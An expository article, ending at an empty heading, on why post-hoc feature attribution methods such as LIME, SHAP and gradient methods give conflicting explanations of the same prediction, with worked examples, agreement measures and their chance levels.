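# Conflicting post-hoc explanations of machine-learning predictions and the case for standard reliability metrics

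## What a post-hoc explanation is

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction that a separate method produces after the model has been trained. Data scientists use these explanations to find out which facts about a case moved the model towards its answer, such as which entries on a loan application moved it towards a refusal. Different methods can give opposite answers about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and most had run into such conflicts. One recalled a loan denial where one explanation showed a bankruptcy moving the model towards denial and another showed it moving the model away. The participant called this "a clear disagreement" and said the prediction deserved trust only if the bankruptcy had counted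 towards the denial.

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features and returns a number, called the prediction. A feature is one item of the input, such as an applicant's income, a word in a document, or a pixel in an image. A classifier's prediction is usually the probability of one class, such as "deny", or a raw score from which the software computes that probability. A global explanation summarises how the model behaves over all its inputs. A local explanation concerns one prediction for one input, and both explanations in the bankruptcy conflict were local.

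The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A loan officer, for example, can read a five-line scoring rule directly. Nobody can read a large random forest this way, because it averages the outputs of many decision trees. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained one with 200 trees on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. To learn why it predicted that a given person earns more than that, one needs a separate method that probes the model from outside.

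The probing usually produces a feature attribution, which is a list $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ with one number per feature. The numbers are normally signed, and a positive number means that the feature pushed the output up. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats attribution as a narrow part of explanation, which also includes counterfactuals (what would have had to differ for the loan to be approved) and comparisons with similar cases.

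### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, rests on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be nearly linear close to one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure. LIME first rewrites the input as parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or the patches of an image. It makes many altered copies by dropping parts at random, and runs the model on every copy. Each copy $z$ gets a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that shrinks with its distance from the original input $x$. LIME then fits a linear model $g$, limited to a handful of features, by making the weighted squared error as small as it can:

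$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy keeps. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache have weights in favour of flu, and the absence of fatigue has a weight against it.

A LIME coefficient is therefore a slope of the stand-in model, and its unit depends on how the analyst encodes the features. For text, it is the change in predicted probability associated with a word being present rather than absent, among nearby variants of the text. For numeric tables, the standard software by default sorts each feature's values into quartiles, so a coefficient for age describes the effect of being in a particular quartile rather than of being a year older. Patel turned this default off and got coefficients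 in probability per standard deviation of the feature.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), Lundberg and Lee's method, uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this input and a reference output, usually the average prediction. The rule needs a value function $v(S)$, which stands in for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected prediction given those features. In practice, the software often fills in the unknown features with values from a background sample of real records and averages the outputs.

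Now let the features enter one at a time. Each entry changes $v$ by some amount, the feature's marginal contribution, and that amount can depend on which features are already in. SHAP averages it over all possible orders of entry:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out feature $i$. The term in brackets is the marginal contribution, and the fraction in front of it is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

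Suppose a model predicts the probability of denial from two features, bankruptcy and income. The average prediction is 0.30. Knowing only the bankruptcy raises it to 0.50, knowing only the income raises it to 0.40, and knowing both raises it to 0.70. Bankruptcy adds 0.20 if it enters first and 0.30 if it enters after income, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.25. Income adds 0.10 if it enters first and 0.20 if it enters second, so its SHAP value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.40, the difference between this prediction and the average one.

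That sum always holds, so a SHAP value is a share of the model's output, measured in probability if the analyst explains a probability and in score points if the analyst explains a raw score. Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values combine this property with two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature never loses credit if its marginal contribution grows or stays the same in every combination. The proof takes the value function as given, but Sarpong and Commey stress that choosing one is a separate decision with its own consequences.

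Exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, samples some of the sets and approximates the values with a weighted linear regression. Patel used 1,500 sampled sets for each explanation and 40 background records to supply values for the features left out of each set. For tree-based models, a variant called TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly.

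### The gradient methods

LIME and KernelSHAP only have to run the model. The remaining methods need its derivatives, so they suit neural networks but not random forests, whose output changes in steps.

The plain gradient is the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input being explained. It measures how fast the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed, in units of output per unit of the feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to draw saliency maps of images. They took its absolute value, so their maps show where a small change to a pixel would affect the class score most, but not whether the change would raise or lower it.

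Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, which turns it into an amount of output. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order Taylor approximation (a straight-line estimate) of the effect of setting the input to zero. A feature whose value is zero therefore always gets a score of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the ball never appears on the map, even when the classifier has recognised it correctly.

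SmoothGrad itself is their answer to another difficulty. A network's derivatives can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, repeats this $n$ times and averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The result has the same unit as the plain gradient, but it is now the average slope in a small neighbourhood. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well on their images, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little difference.

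Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from a baseline input $x'$ chosen to stand for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, accumulates the gradients on the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

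Integrated Gradients gives each feature a number in units of the output, and the numbers add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues show why it helps to average gradients between the baseline and the input, using a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the plain gradient is 0, because a tiny change in $x$ doesn't change the output there. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1, the full rise. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

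A linear model makes the units easy to compare. Suppose each missed payment adds 0.02 to the predicted probability of denial, whatever the other features are. One applicant has missed three payments, the average applicant has missed one, and the standard deviation is 1.5.

| Method | Number for "missed payments" | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, on standardised features | 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 | probability per standard deviation |
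| SHAP, against the average applicant | 0.02 × (3 − 1) = 0.04 | probability |
| Plain gradient | 0.02 | probability per missed payment |
| Gradient times input | 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 | probability |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | probability per missed payment |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of no missed payments | 0.02 × (3 − 0) = 0.06 | probability |

Practitioners seem to be well aware that the raw values from different explanation methods are not directly comparable. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said so. They expected the methods to agree instead on the top features, their order and their signs.

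### Why there is usually no ground truth

Anyone can check the arithmetic in that table, but it is much harder to tell whether a correctly computed attribution is the right one. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) use four methods to explain a neural network's diabetes prediction for one patient. The patient's body-mass index lowered the prediction according to SHAP but raised it according to Integrated Gradients. The researchers write that no oracle exists that could supply the true explanation for a real case.

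An engineer with full access to the network can reproduce every multiplication in it, but the computation contains no entry for "contribution of body-mass index". That quantity exists only once somebody has defined what a contribution is. The right definition is disputed even for linear models. Researchers often treat the coefficients as the true contributions, but Rawal and colleagues object that the coefficients are the same for every input, whereas a local explanation ought to depend on the case. In the example above, the coefficient is 0.02 both for someone with ten missed payments and for someone with none.

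Knowledge of the subject does not reveal what a model relies on either. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates the truth about the data from the truth about the model. Doctors know that glucose matters in diabetes, but a given network may have learned to rely on an accidental pattern in the records instead. A correct explanation of that network would have to show that pattern.

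It is hard to test a feature's importance by removing it and observing the output, because real records have no blank to put in its place. The tester has to insert some value, and the altered record may resemble nothing in the training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by building artificial datasets from which they can remove parts cleanly. They treat the resulting change in output as the true importance, which gives a ground-truth explanation for the artificial case, provided that importance means the effect of removal. Sundararajan and colleagues had already found that, on real data, none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or a side effect of altering the input.

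### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

Without known correct explanations to compare against, people judge explanations by other qualities, three of which are easy to confuse. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Faithfulness matters whenever someone treats the explanation as evidence about the model, such as a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs. Other writers refer to the model's "reasoning process" instead of its behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on differing assumptions.

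Stability is how little an explanation changes when it arguably should not change. The term covers two situations, one of which is a rerun on the same input. LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad all draw random samples, so a second run gives somewhat different numbers. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this for LIME by correlating the feature rankings from repeated runs. At the settings used in Patel's experiment, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than KernelSHAP.

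The other situation is a slight change in the input. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and they search for cases where this fails. They altered a photograph of a dog almost imperceptibly, and the network's confidence fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map changed markedly.

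An explanation method can be stable without being faithful. For example, a method that returned the same list for every applicant would be perfectly stable but useless. A faithful explanation can also be unstable. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree whose root splits on whether one feature is above or below 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down separate branches, which may use entirely different features, so a correct explanation has to change too. One of the definitions in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring stability only under small changes to unimportant features, but applying it requires already knowing which features are unimportant.

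Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it must be kept separate from faithfulness, because people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. If they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model works.

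An implausible explanation can be valuable. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, so the explanation revealed a fault in the training data. The data scientist with the two bankruptcy explanations also judged by plausibility. People expect a bankruptcy to count towards a denial, but that expectation is about lending and cannot show which explanation described the model.

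## Measuring how far two explanations disagree

The data scientist with the two bankruptcy explanations could see the conflict without a formula, but measuring how common such conflicts are requires one, because it means comparing thousands of pairs of explanations by the same rule. Krishna and colleagues based their rule on what practitioners count as disagreement. They interviewed each of the 25 data scientists, all from US technology or finance companies, for half an hour. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often encountered some form of disagreement. These recollections show that regular users of the methods know the problem well, but they don't measure what share of predictions it affects.

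Twenty-one participants saw a disagreement mainly when two explanations gave different sets of top features, usually the first five to ten. Nineteen saw one when a top feature had opposite signs, and 18 when the top features were in a different order. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features that mattered to them, such as whether salary counts for more than credit score in a loan approval. Because the participants did not consider raw values comparable across methods, Krishna and colleagues used the values only to rank the features and identify their signs.

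### Six measures

Let $a$ and $b$ be two explanations of the same prediction. $T_a$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute values in $a$, $r_a(i)$ is the rank of feature $i$, and $s_a(i)$ is its sign. Four of the measures compare the two top-$k$ lists:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(i) = r_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

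$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : s_a(i) = s_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{signed rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(i) = r_b(i),\ s_a(i) = s_b(i)\}|}{k}$$

Each runs from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean more disagreement. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement instead work on a set $F$ of $q$ features that the user chooses, which may be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite orders. Without ties it equals

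$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_{i \in F} \bigl(r_a(i) - r_b(i)\bigr)^2}{q(q^2 - 1)}$$

with the ranks counted within $F$. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{q}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,a \text{ and } b \text{ order } i \text{ and } j \text{ the same way}\,\bigr]$$

Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision. List A has debt (+), income (−) and age (+), in that order. List B has debt (+), age (−) and income (−). The lists contain the same three features, so feature agreement is 1. Only debt has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Debt and income have the same signs in both, so sign agreement is 2/3. Only debt matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 1/3. Over the three features, rank correlation is 0.5, and pairwise rank agreement is 2/3 because only income and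 age swap places. The same two lists therefore score anywhere from 1/3 to 1, depending on which kind of agreement is measured.

Rank agreement is especially severe. If list B put one new feature at the top and then followed list A exactly, every shared feature would move down a place and rank agreement would be 0. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Krishna and colleagues add a softer variant that gives partial credit for near misses:

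$$\text{weighted rank agreement} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in T_a \cap T_b} \left(1 - \frac{|r_a(i) - r_b(i)|}{k}\right)$$

With $k = 5$, the shifted list would score 0.64. None of these measures accounts for how close two features' values were before they swapped ranks. If income has a value of −0.101 and age a value of 0.100, a negligible change swaps their ranks, and the scores fall as far as they would if the values had been far apart.

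### Six methods on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which form 15 pairs. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each of two tables of personal data, COMPAS and German Credit, but did not apply the gradient methods to the tree models. COMPAS holds seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predict whether a commercial score rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. German Credit holds 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers also used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, to sort news sentences by topic, and a ready-made image classifier, ResNet-18, to classify 1,449 photographs. For the methods that draw samples, they raised the number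 of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, so too few samples should account for little of the disagreement.

For the neural network on COMPAS, the journal version reports that 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, compared with 10 in the 2022 preprint. A negative correlation means that features ranked high by one method tend to be ranked low by the other. The count does not measure how many of the 1,198 test cases had negative correlations for each pair.

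The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The missed-payments example has the same split, between slopes and amounts. When the researchers later studied how people choose between conflicting explanations, everyone who compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad found at least some agreement, and everyone who compared it with Integrated Gradients found disagreement.

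On news text, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61 per cent of their top words. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's from 0.2 to 0.4.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail may matter a great deal. Their experiment cannot settle this because they changed the methods and the level of detail together. They did not compare LIME with KernelSHAP on pixels, or the gradient methods on regions.

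### What two random lists would score

A score of 0.7 sounds like substantial agreement, but on COMPAS two lists drawn at random would do as well. Any two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement at $k = 5$ cannot fall below 0.6. *Overlapping Probabilities of Top Ranking Gene Lists*, a work on comparing gene rankings, gives the formula for the probability that two random lists share exactly $m$ items. For lists of length $k$ out of $d$ features, it is

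$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{d-k}{k-m}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

If two explanations each pick their top five of seven features at random, they share three features with probability 10/21, four with probability 10/21 and all five with probability 1/21. They share 25/7 features on average, and dividing by five gives a feature agreement of 5/7, or about 0.71.

For two random lists, rank agreement averages $1/d$ for any $k$, because any given position holds the same feature in both lists with probability $1/d$. If each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, the two measures that also require matching signs average half as much as their unsigned counterparts. The table applies these rules to the experiment, using 44 words as the length of an average news sentence.

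| Measure | COMPAS, top 5 of 7 | German Credit, top 5 of 20 | News, top 11 of about 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These chance levels change how several published findings should be read. Krishna and colleagues note that on COMPAS the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures, but random lists would produce the same pattern. On news text, a rank agreement of 0.09 would be poor for anyone who needs the lists to match, but it is about four times the chance level.

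Chance also complicates comparisons between datasets. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, and the researchers suggest that German Credit's larger number of features may be one reason. The extra features would lower the score even for random lists, from 0.14 to 0.05. The journal version also compares four tabular datasets with 7 to 128 features, using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels do not depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically between these datasets, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest one.

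On COMPAS, rank agreement fell as $k$ grew. The rank agreement expected by chance does not depend on $k$, so the methods did agree more about the top positions than about the lower ones.

Researchers who study feature selection, the choice of which inputs to give a model in the first place, dealt with this problem earlier. They have a standard correction, Kuncheva's consistency index, which *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) uses to compare sets of genes. For two lists of length $k$ with $m$ features in common, it is

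$$\frac{md - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. When two explanations each select their top five of seven features, sharing four gives a feature agreement of 0.8 but an index of only 0.3, and sharing three gives an index of −0.4. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) scored all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, and the only measure without a correction for chance behaved very differently from the rest. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists correction for chance among the properties a stability measure needs, and cites earlier work showing that many popular measures lack at least one of these properties.

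A uniformly random list may still be too weak a baseline. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the sentences that different language models select from the same document. Two models overlapped by 62.3 per cent, but sentence position alone accounted for 42.0 of those percentage points. Attribution methods could overlap for similar reasons, for example if they all tended to give high scores to unusual words regardless of how the model used them. Chance agreement can also be high when comparing signs. If two methods each mark 80 per cent of features as positive, their signs will match 68 per cent of the time by chance, rather than half the time.

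Perfect agreement is also unrealistic because a method that uses random samples gives somewhat different explanations each time it runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the input fixed and redrew SHAP's 100 background records. For one loan applicant in the German Credit data, two runs shared none of their top three features. That version of the data has 16 features, and two random top-three lists would share no features about half the time. The researchers chose this applicant as an illustration, but they found substantial variation across several datasets and models, even for high-confidence predictions.

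Hwang and colleagues judge when such variation is large by shuffling copies of one ranking by a controlled amount and measuring how far apart the copies end up. They also found that the ordinary distance between two sets of SHAP values can be small even when the top feature changes, which supports the practitioners' preference for comparing ranked lists. A study that runs SHAP once and LIME once may therefore count SHAP's own variation as disagreement between the two methods. Running each method several times would separate that variation from disagreement between the methods.

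Measured disagreement also depends on how many top features are compared. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME rankings for a whole model shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. The threshold for counting a disagreement can matter even more. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different models that make the same prediction, not different methods on one model. In that study, 76.8 per cent of the pairs disagreed if one differing top-three feature was enough to count, but only 8.0 per cent did if all three had to differ.

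### Measurements on language models

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) had already measured disagreement on text before the interviews, in *Order in the Court*. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, two SHAP variants and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a baseline input. They explained 500 predictions from each of five datasets, once for a recurrent network and once for DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models). They used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, $\tau$ is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus one.

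The average $\tau$ between methods was 0.27, with 0.43 for the recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT. These averages leave out comparisons between a method and the SHAP variant built on it, because those pairs agree by design. On DistilBERT, two methods ordered about 55 per cent of word pairs the same way, against 50 per cent by chance. On one set of film reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT correlated at 0.87 for the recurrent network and at 0.05 for DistilBERT. In the follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely and colleagues report similar results with Spearman and Pearson correlations, so the low agreement does not depend on the choice of Kendall's $\tau$.

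A correlation over every word in a sentence may still exaggerate how much two methods disagree. They can agree on the three words that decided a prediction but order the other twenty almost arbitrarily, and those twenty will dominate the score. Unimportant words can also raise a score if a measure counts leaving the same word out of both top lists as agreement. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) addresses both problems by choosing the length of the top list separately for each sentence and ignoring words that no method selects.

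Measurements from 2026 suggest that related explanation methods agree more with each other than with unrelated ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) assigns contributions to 116 features, which are patterns of activity that researchers have isolated inside a language model, rather than to words. Integrated Gradients and another gradient method correlated strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. The weights of a small classifier that reads the same features correlated with none of the three. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports a similar division among methods that trace a language model's output to its training examples instead of its input. These methods cluster by family, but when they are compared by the rankings they produce, only the family that uses embeddings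 (numerical summaries of texts) still forms a cluster.

*CALM* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with SHAP and LIME largely agreeing on the words that most influence its culturally aware language model. The comparison averages each word's scores over a test set, then shows the 50 words with the highest average across both methods. Both steps favour agreement, because averaging smooths out conflicts over individual predictions and a word that only one method rates highly is less likely to make the list.

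Language models can also explain their own decisions without a separate method. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) had models decide whether two records describe the same thing. The models then scored each feature's importance and proposed a change that would reverse the decision. ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1 often proposed changing features they had given low importance scores, while Claude-4.6 was more consistent. This mismatch is weaker evidence of a contradiction than two conflicting attributions, since changing an important feature may not be enough by itself to reverse a decision.

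### Agreement is not accuracy

Before 2021, some researchers had treated a high correlation with established methods as evidence that a new explanation method was faithful. Neely and colleagues disagree, arguing that a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful to it. For example, if two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which should rank higher. Their results also make the assumption hard to defend, because if agreement measured quality, at most one of the methods they compared could be close to correct on DistilBERT.

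*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, points out that two explanation methods can agree closely and both be wrong. It treats strong disagreement as a warning not to trust a single explanation without further checks.

How serious the warning is depends on whether the two methods were meant to compute the same quantity. Sarpong and Commey observe that the plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so agreement between them would be surprising. They propose first checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their value functions and baselines. The analyst next measures each method's approximation error against a longer run, and reports a substantive disagreement only if these checks reveal no mismatch. For models that generate text, even checking that the output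 is the same needs care. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that rescaling the score being explained can change the ranking of the input words, even when it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

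## Why methods give different answers about the same prediction

Different methods can give the same feature opposite signs even when every calculation is correct. Suppose a lender's model computes a score with the formula

$$f(a, b) = 3a - a^2 + b$$

where $a$ is the applicant's existing debt in tens of thousands of dollars and $b$ is the number of years in the current job. Higher scores favour approval. The score rises with debt up to 15,000 dollars, as it might if moderate borrowers have a record of repayment, and falls beyond that. One applicant has $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, which gives a score of 3.

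The derivative with respect to $a$ is $3 - 2a$, so the plain gradient for debt is −1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the applicant with a reference instead. Because debt and job tenure enter this score separately, both methods take the applicant's value of $3a - a^2$, which is 2, and subtract the reference's value.

| Method | Number for debt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1 | Would slightly more debt raise the score? |
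| SHAP or Integrated Gradients, reference $a = 0$ | 2 − 0 = +2 | How does the score compare with having no debt? |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients, reference $a = 1.5$ | 2 − 2.25 = −0.25 | How does the score compare with having 15,000 dollars of debt? |

An applicant considering borrowing more needs the −1, while someone who wants to know whether having borrowed at all has helped needs the +2. LIME gives a slope of −1 if it adds symmetric noise to the debt figure, and a coefficient of +2 if it compares the debt with no debt.

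### The reference

Two methods can use different references even when both appear to use "the average". Suppose half of all applicants have no debt and half owe 30,000 dollars. Average debt is then 15,000 dollars, or $a = 1.5$, but $3a - a^2$ is 0 for every applicant. SHAP compares the applicant with the average output for this population, so debt contributes +2. Integrated Gradients starts from one imaginary applicant with average debt, so the contribution is −0.25.

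Changing the reference can also move credit from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With (1, 0), it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs from the reference. They consider both results valid, and see dependence on the reference as a fault only when researchers omit the reference from their report or present their result as the only possible one.

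Some references are still poor choices for a given purpose. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns that areas of an image that match a constant baseline can get low scores even when they are important. It also notes that scientists can deliberately vary the baseline to investigate different questions. In lending, the choice of reference can change the reasons a refused applicant receives.

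### The neighbourhood

The methods also differ in which altered inputs they take into account. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all do a version of what LIME does, which is to fit a simple model $g$ to the full model $f$ around the input $x$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

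$\mathcal{G}$ is a class of simple models, here linear ones. The random alteration $\xi$ comes from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, which defines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the altered input. The eight methods differ only in their neighbourhood and their loss.

| Method | Altered inputs | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the features | Slopes |
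| Plain gradient | The same, with the noise shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Random noise added to the features | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with closer copies weighted more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
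| Occlusion | One feature changed at a time | Outputs |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. The scheme includes Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, but it does not cover some methods, such as DeepLIFT.

In the debt example, the plain gradient corresponds to the tangent to the curve at $a = 2$, and Integrated Gradients from zero corresponds to the straight line between the points at $a = 0$ and $a = 2$. With $b$ fixed at 1, the true score at $a = 2.1$ is 2.89. The tangent gives 2.9 there, while the line gives 3.1 because it slopes upward where the score is falling. At $a = 0$, the line matches the true score of 1, but the tangent gives 5.

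Han and colleagues turn this trade-off into a "no free lunch" theorem. They define the distance between the model and the simple class as

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

The quantity $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is the smallest maximum error that any of the simple models can achieve in approximating $f$. However well an explanation fits $f$ in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. This is because the explanation is itself one of the simple models, so it must be wrong by at least that much at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

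If $f$ already belongs to the simple class, the distance is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The bad neighbourhood may also lie far from any realistic input, so the theorem doesn't show that it matters in practice. The theorem does rule out an explanation that is best everywhere when the distance is above zero, but a user who can specify the relevant neighbourhood can still find the best explanation for it.

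Han and colleagues show that, for linear models, methods that add noise return the model's weights, while methods that scale features or set them to zero return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This is the same split between slopes and amounts as in the missed-payments example, and it matches the pairs of gradient methods that agreed closely on COMPAS. Han and colleagues found the same two groups when they explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national health and economic data.

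They then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important, expecting the output to change little if the method was good. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced those features with zeros. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when the test added noise to them. The choice of test therefore largely determines which method appears best.

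Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover $f$ perfectly when $f$ is simple, which for continuous features favours the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. This is based on the assumption that a linear model's weights are its correct explanation, which Rawal and colleagues dispute. A user who wants to know how much each feature contributes relative to a reference has no reason to prefer slopes. The case against methods that only keep a feature or set it to zero is stronger, because they can miss a model's behaviour altogether. For example, $\sin(\pi x)$ is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so KernelSHAP and occlusion with a zero reference give the feature an attribution of zero at $x = 1$, even though the slope there is $-\pi$.

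### Correlated features

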